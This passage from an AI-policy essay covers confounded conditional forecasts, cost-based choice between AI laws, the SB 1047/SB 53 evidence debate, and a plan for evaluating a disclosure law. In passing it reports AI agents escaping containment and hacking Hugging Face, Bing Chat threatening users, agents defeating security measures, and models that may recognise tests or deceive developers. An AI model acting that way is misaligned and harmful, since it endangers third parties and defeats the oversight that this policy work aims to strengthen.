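Forecasters can estimate the probability of a harm both if a policy passes and if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities may reflect something that influences both the policy's passage and the harm, rather than the policy's effect. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A forecaster could correctly predict a worse economy if that party wins, even if its policies would help.

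AI laws have the same problem, because legislators are more likely to act when the danger looks serious. Suppose the next year will turn out to be either alarming or calm, and that a proposed law would cut the risk of a later catastrophe by a fifth in both cases:

| | Alarming year | Calm year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
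| Risk with the law | 8% | 0.8% |

The overall risk is 6.4% if the law passes, because the year was probably alarming, and 1.8% if it fails, because the year was probably calm. A perfectly accurate forecaster would give these two figures, and a careless reader would conclude that the law more than triples the risk. The error can also make a law look better than it is. If mainly careful governments adopt a law, the same reader would attribute the effects of their care to the law.

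The remedy is to compare forecasts for equally alarming years. In an alarming year, the law cuts the risk from 10% to 8%, which is its real effect. Alexander suggests adding other possible common causes in the same way and asking for a forecast for every combination. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters. The method still fails if the list leaves out an important common cause.

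AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and experts there told Alexander that AI probably still trails the best human forecasters on these. The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This lets them observe the counterfactual repeatedly and check whether a forecaster predicted the decision's effect. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging, but its rules are fixed, and real developers and governments can respond to a law in ways the game doesn't include.

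It can also help to ask forecasters just before a close vote, when they already know whether the year has been alarming and the outcome may depend on one or two undecided legislators. The difference between their forecasts with and without the law then depends less on the state of the world and more on what they expect the law itself to do.

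## Choosing policies on incomplete evidence

Governments have to decide on AI laws long before they can learn from models, experts or trials how much those laws would reduce risk. Baldwin distinguishes whether a policy works from whether a government should use it, two questions that people often merge in such decisions. A policy that usually fails can still be the right choice if the alternatives are worse or cost too much. In Baldwin's example, hearing that swimming is a poor way to travel is of little use to someone who can only sink or swim.

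Pape concluded directly from a success rate of about 5% that sanctions can't reliably replace force. Baldwin objects that a low success rate means little without the success rates and costs of the alternatives. He responds to the 35% success rate that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found by quoting another political scientist's question, "low compared to what?" Estimates of how often countries win the wars they start range from 40% to 72%. Baldwin distrusts these estimates because the studies seldom define victory carefully or count the cost of the war. Cost can rule out an option that would work, as it kept the United States from using nuclear weapons to force Iraq out of Kuwait in August 1990.

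Inaction is also an alternative, and it has consequences. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States had already agreed to sell it 25 million tons of grain that year. Some critics of the 1980 grain embargo said the United States should have done nothing, which would have meant going ahead with the largest Soviet grain deal on record. A government that passes no AI law leaves developers to follow or weaken their own frameworks while their models improve. It should compare a proposed law with that future rather than with the present.

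Baldwin judges success on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Sanctions | An AI law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | How much the target's behaviour changes, on which issues, and in how many countries | How much danger the law removes, from which risks and which developers |
| Costs to the user | The sender's lost trade | Public spending, and the loss of useful products |
| Costs to the target | What defiance costs the target | Fines for violations |
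| Stakes for the user | How much the sender's goal matters | How much harm the law could prevent |
| Stakes for the target | How much the target would give up by conceding | How much profit or freedom developers would give up |

Two of Baldwin's criteria need care when the target is a company. He counts costs to the target as a success because they punish defiance, but most of an AI law's cost to companies comes from complying with it, and that is a loss to the society the law protects. He also gives more credit for harder tasks. This makes sense when judging how powerful a tool is, but a government choosing between laws should ignore it, because preventing a death is worth the same however strongly developers resisted.

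### When the less effective policy is the better choice

Suppose again that an AI-assisted epidemic has a 2% chance each year and would kill 100,000 people, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. A government can license every new model, or it can require incident reports and inspect developers. Licensing would cut the risk more, but it would also delay many useful products. Other health and safety programmes could prevent one death for every $10 million.

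| | Licensing | Reports and inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in risk | 30% | 20% |
| Expected deaths avoided a year | 600 | 400 |
| Cost a year | $6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Deaths that the $5.5 billion difference could prevent elsewhere | 0 | 550 |
| Total | 600 | 950 |

The fourth row follows a rule that Baldwin takes from the economist Herbert Simon. Comparing a cheap policy that achieves little with an expensive one that achieves a lot is a mistake unless the cheap option includes whatever else the money saved could do.

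Much of that money belongs to companies and their customers, so the government can't simply move it to a vaccination programme. But reports and inspections are still the better choice if at least $2 billion of the $5.5 billion does this much good elsewhere.

The government also doesn't need to know exactly how well licensing works. With the other figures fixed, licensing would have to cut the risk by more than 47.5% to be the better choice. A study that narrowed the estimate from "20% to 40%" to "28% to 32%" would be expensive and wouldn't change the decision. The death toll matters more here, because licensing would be the better choice if the epidemic would kill more than 275,000 people.

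### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required audits of frontier developers and prohibited some releases. Members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science." Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these and similar statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue against the standard of proof they imply.

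The most careful version of the position they criticise comes from Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and would stick with existing regulation until people understand the marginal risks.

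Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, because restricting AI can't remove a danger that the internet already poses. The laboratory trial with novices measured it by giving the comparison group the internet alone. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose 5% of attempts at something dangerous succeed with the internet alone, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Each model looks only slightly worse than the one before, but the success rate with the fifth is 15%, three times the rate with the internet alone.

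California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, deals with this in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model provides similar information.

Other opponents, such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that policymakers shouldn't act on estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from highly capable AI at all, because nobody has past data with which to calibrate them. They have a point, because anyone can justify almost any rule by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous death toll. In the example above, raising the assumed toll from 100,000 to a million reverses the choice without any new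 evidence. But a government that rejects a law for lack of data is also relying on an uncalibrated estimate, namely that the risk is too small to justify the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, treats predictions, simulations and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harms.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A good record can hide a growing danger, too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation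 for years. That history is a reason to ask who is demanding proof, but it doesn't make every such demand unreasonable.

Their main argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how they work and what they record, as nutrition labels do. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule at once, because the rule produces the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process regulation:

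| Area | Goals |
| --- | --- |
| Government capacity | AI institutes; registration of frontier models |
| Documents that developers must produce | Basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Access to those documents | Publication with redactions; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
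| Other evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15. The United States and Britain each fully met one, by having an AI institute.

The argument is strong because developers hold most of the evidence and have reason to keep it private. Its weakness is that it assumes a reporting rule will produce that evidence. SB 53 failed to do so in an early test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Many near misses fall outside the law because three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve harm that has already occurred, and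 the fourth covers only models that deceive their developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The two sides also agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept disclosure, and they disagree mostly about when to go beyond it. Bommasani's group called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role. Among supporters of limited regulation, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving developers room to experiment.

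Events in 2026 moved California in that direction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors, says that risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons, as well as AI agents that defeated companies' security measures. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Two months later the state went further and proposed minimum standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

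California was fortunate that the warnings came before any catastrophe and became public. The state responded, so people who wanted to wait can say that waiting worked. But a government can't count on getting public warnings in time, especially if its own reporting law doesn't cover them.

### How much proof a rule needs

The right standard of proof depends on what the rule costs and what waiting costs. Suppose that each policy in the earlier example either works as described or does nothing, and that two more years of research would show which. Acting now wastes two years of costs if the policy is useless. Waiting loses two years of benefits if it works. Valuing each death avoided at $10 million gives these thresholds:

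| | Licensing | Reports and inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost over two years | $12 billion | $1 billion |
| Benefit over two years if the policy works | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Lowest chance of working that justifies acting now | 100% | 12.5% |

The government should adopt licensing now only if it is certain that licensing works, but a one-in-eight chance of success is enough to justify requiring reports and inspections. Bommasani's group is therefore right about expensive rules, and Casper and colleagues about cheap ones. The calculation leaves out two considerations. Incident reports would generate evidence, which makes acting early more attractive, but a rule is hard to repeal once officials and companies depend on it, which is a reason to wait.

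A reporting rule can also become expensive if regulators keep adding tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that calls for evidence-based policy don't establish how much evaluation a regulator can legally justify requiring. A threshold like the one above would at least force a regulator to state what it expects another test to achieve.

### An evaluation plan for a disclosure law

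Suppose a state is about to adopt a statute like SB 53 that would require 12 developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The state can plan its evaluation before the statute takes effect, when doing so takes the fewest resources.

The legislature should start by recording goals that the statute could fail to meet. SB 53 declares an intent "to create more transparency," which almost any new document would satisfy. Better goals would be that within a year developers report at least 80% of incidents, that within two years they fix the cause of most reported incidents within 90 days, and that within three years incidents per million agent tasks fall by a quarter. "Incident" should include any case in which a model gets past a safeguard that its developer relied on, even if no one is harmed.

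Other states make a poor comparison group because a developer that changes its practices for one state will usually change them everywhere. California, New York and Illinois also now have such similar laws that they have created a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state could instead use a lottery to choose six of the 12 developers to start a year before the others. If five of the early six and only one of the late six started to fix incidents within 90 days, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 4% of the time. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, particularly if the late starters prepare in advance.

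The baseline should cover the year before anyone proposed the statute. Developers could hand over their incident logs for that year in confidence, and the state could save copies of their frameworks. The logs will be incomplete, partly because, as Casper and colleagues note, lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. As a result, incidents before the statute will seem rarer than they were.

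Each link in the causal chain needs its own measure:

| Link | Measure | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | Share of incidents found by inspectors that developers had reported | Developers may keep some incidents out of their logs |
| Changed behaviour | Fixes, added safeguards and delayed releases that internal records attribute to the statute | Staff may credit the statute for changes already planned |
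| Less exposure | How often government testers get past safeguards, and how much use shifts to models outside the statute | Models may recognise the tests |
| Less harm | Incidents per million agent tasks, weighted by how few safeguards were left | Rates may change because the models did |

The state can also use the compliance measure to correct the incident count. Inspectors could choose 24 of the 144 developer-months in a year (12 developers over 12 months) by lottery and read the full logs. Suppose they find 40 incidents, of which developers had reported 30, or 75%. If the state received 180 reports that year, the true number of incidents was about 240. The next year the state receives 216 reports, and inspectors find that developers reported 90% of incidents. The true number is again about 240, so the 36 additional reports came from better reporting. With 40 incidents in the sample,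 the 75% could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, so the state should inspect more months if its budget allows.

The state should also log threatened measures, including those that never take effect, as the TIES database does for sanctions. Each entry would give the date of the bill, hearing or warning letter, the changes sought, and what developers did before and after. The log should include cases where developers weaken their frameworks before a rule makes those frameworks binding. California's November proposals already qualify for inclusion.

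Evaluators should measure costs as carefully as benefits. Officials would record their own spending, and developers would report staff hours and delayed releases on a standard form. Developers have reason to exaggerate their costs, so inspectors should check these figures in the same sample of months.

### Deciding in advance what would change the law

The statute should name a review date, such as three years after it starts, and give the review to a body that doesn't enforce it. The legislature should also decide beforehand how it would respond to each possible finding. Otherwise supporters and opponents will both find something in the results to justify what they already wanted.

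| Finding at the review | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Developers report at least 80% of incidents, the statute led to most of the fixes, and costs are within the agreed limit | Extend |
| Serious incidents fall outside the definition, or developers have made their frameworks vaguer | Revise the definition, or set minimum content for frameworks |
| Developers report less than half of incidents | Revise enforcement, and repeal the duty if a further year brings no improvement |
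| Developers report most incidents, but neither they nor officials act on the reports | Repeal the duty, and consider whether a substantive rule would do more |
| No catastrophe has happened | None on this ground alone |

The last row matters because three years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that a law works, yet politicians will be tempted to cite them in its favour. A law also shouldn't be repealed just because incidents show no statistically clear fall, since 12 developers are too few to reveal a moderate effect. The table's grounds for repeal all concern reporting and behaviour, where three years of records can be convincing.

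### What existing laws already provide

Much of the plan already exists in American state laws, though no single law contains all of it.

| Part of the plan | Already in law | Cheap addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | California requires them within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Include near misses and the number of agent tasks |
| Record of changed frameworks | California requires developers to publish a material change and their reasons within 30 days | Keep every version in a public archive |
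| Baseline | New York requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027 | Ask for earlier incident logs at registration |
| Staggered start | Illinois begins some duties in 2027 and others in 2028 | Choose by lottery which developers start first |
| Independent checks | Illinois requires a yearly outside audit | Repeat a random sample of the audits |
| Review | California reviews its definitions every year | Review the law's effects as well |

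Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for telling the public what developers intend to do without verifying that they do it. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But developers hire the auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors under a separate law, and a state with such a registry could assign auditors at random for little more than the cost of running the lottery.

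New York's registration deadline is also a good time to collect a baseline. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration and set up an enforcement unit. Asking for last year's incident logs would add one item to a form developers must already complete, although the state may need new legal powers to require an answer.

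Researchers will also need better access to the reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Nobody could use such a summary to compare early and late starters, or to check whether one developer accounts for most of the incidents. There are good reasons to keep details of security weaknesses private, but vetted researchers could analyse the full reports on the state's own computers and publish only the results.

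California's review of definitions covers which models and developers the law should apply to, but not whether the law changes what developers do. Extending the review to cover this would take little extra work, since the Department of Technology already has to gather recent evidence each year.

If California adopts its November proposals all at once, evaluators won't be able to separate the effects of minimum standards, independent testing and wider reporting. Starting the wider reporting a year before the minimum standards would provide a baseline and delay only the standards. The power to order an emergency shutdown should start immediately, because the harm from a year's delay could far outweigh the value of the evaluation.
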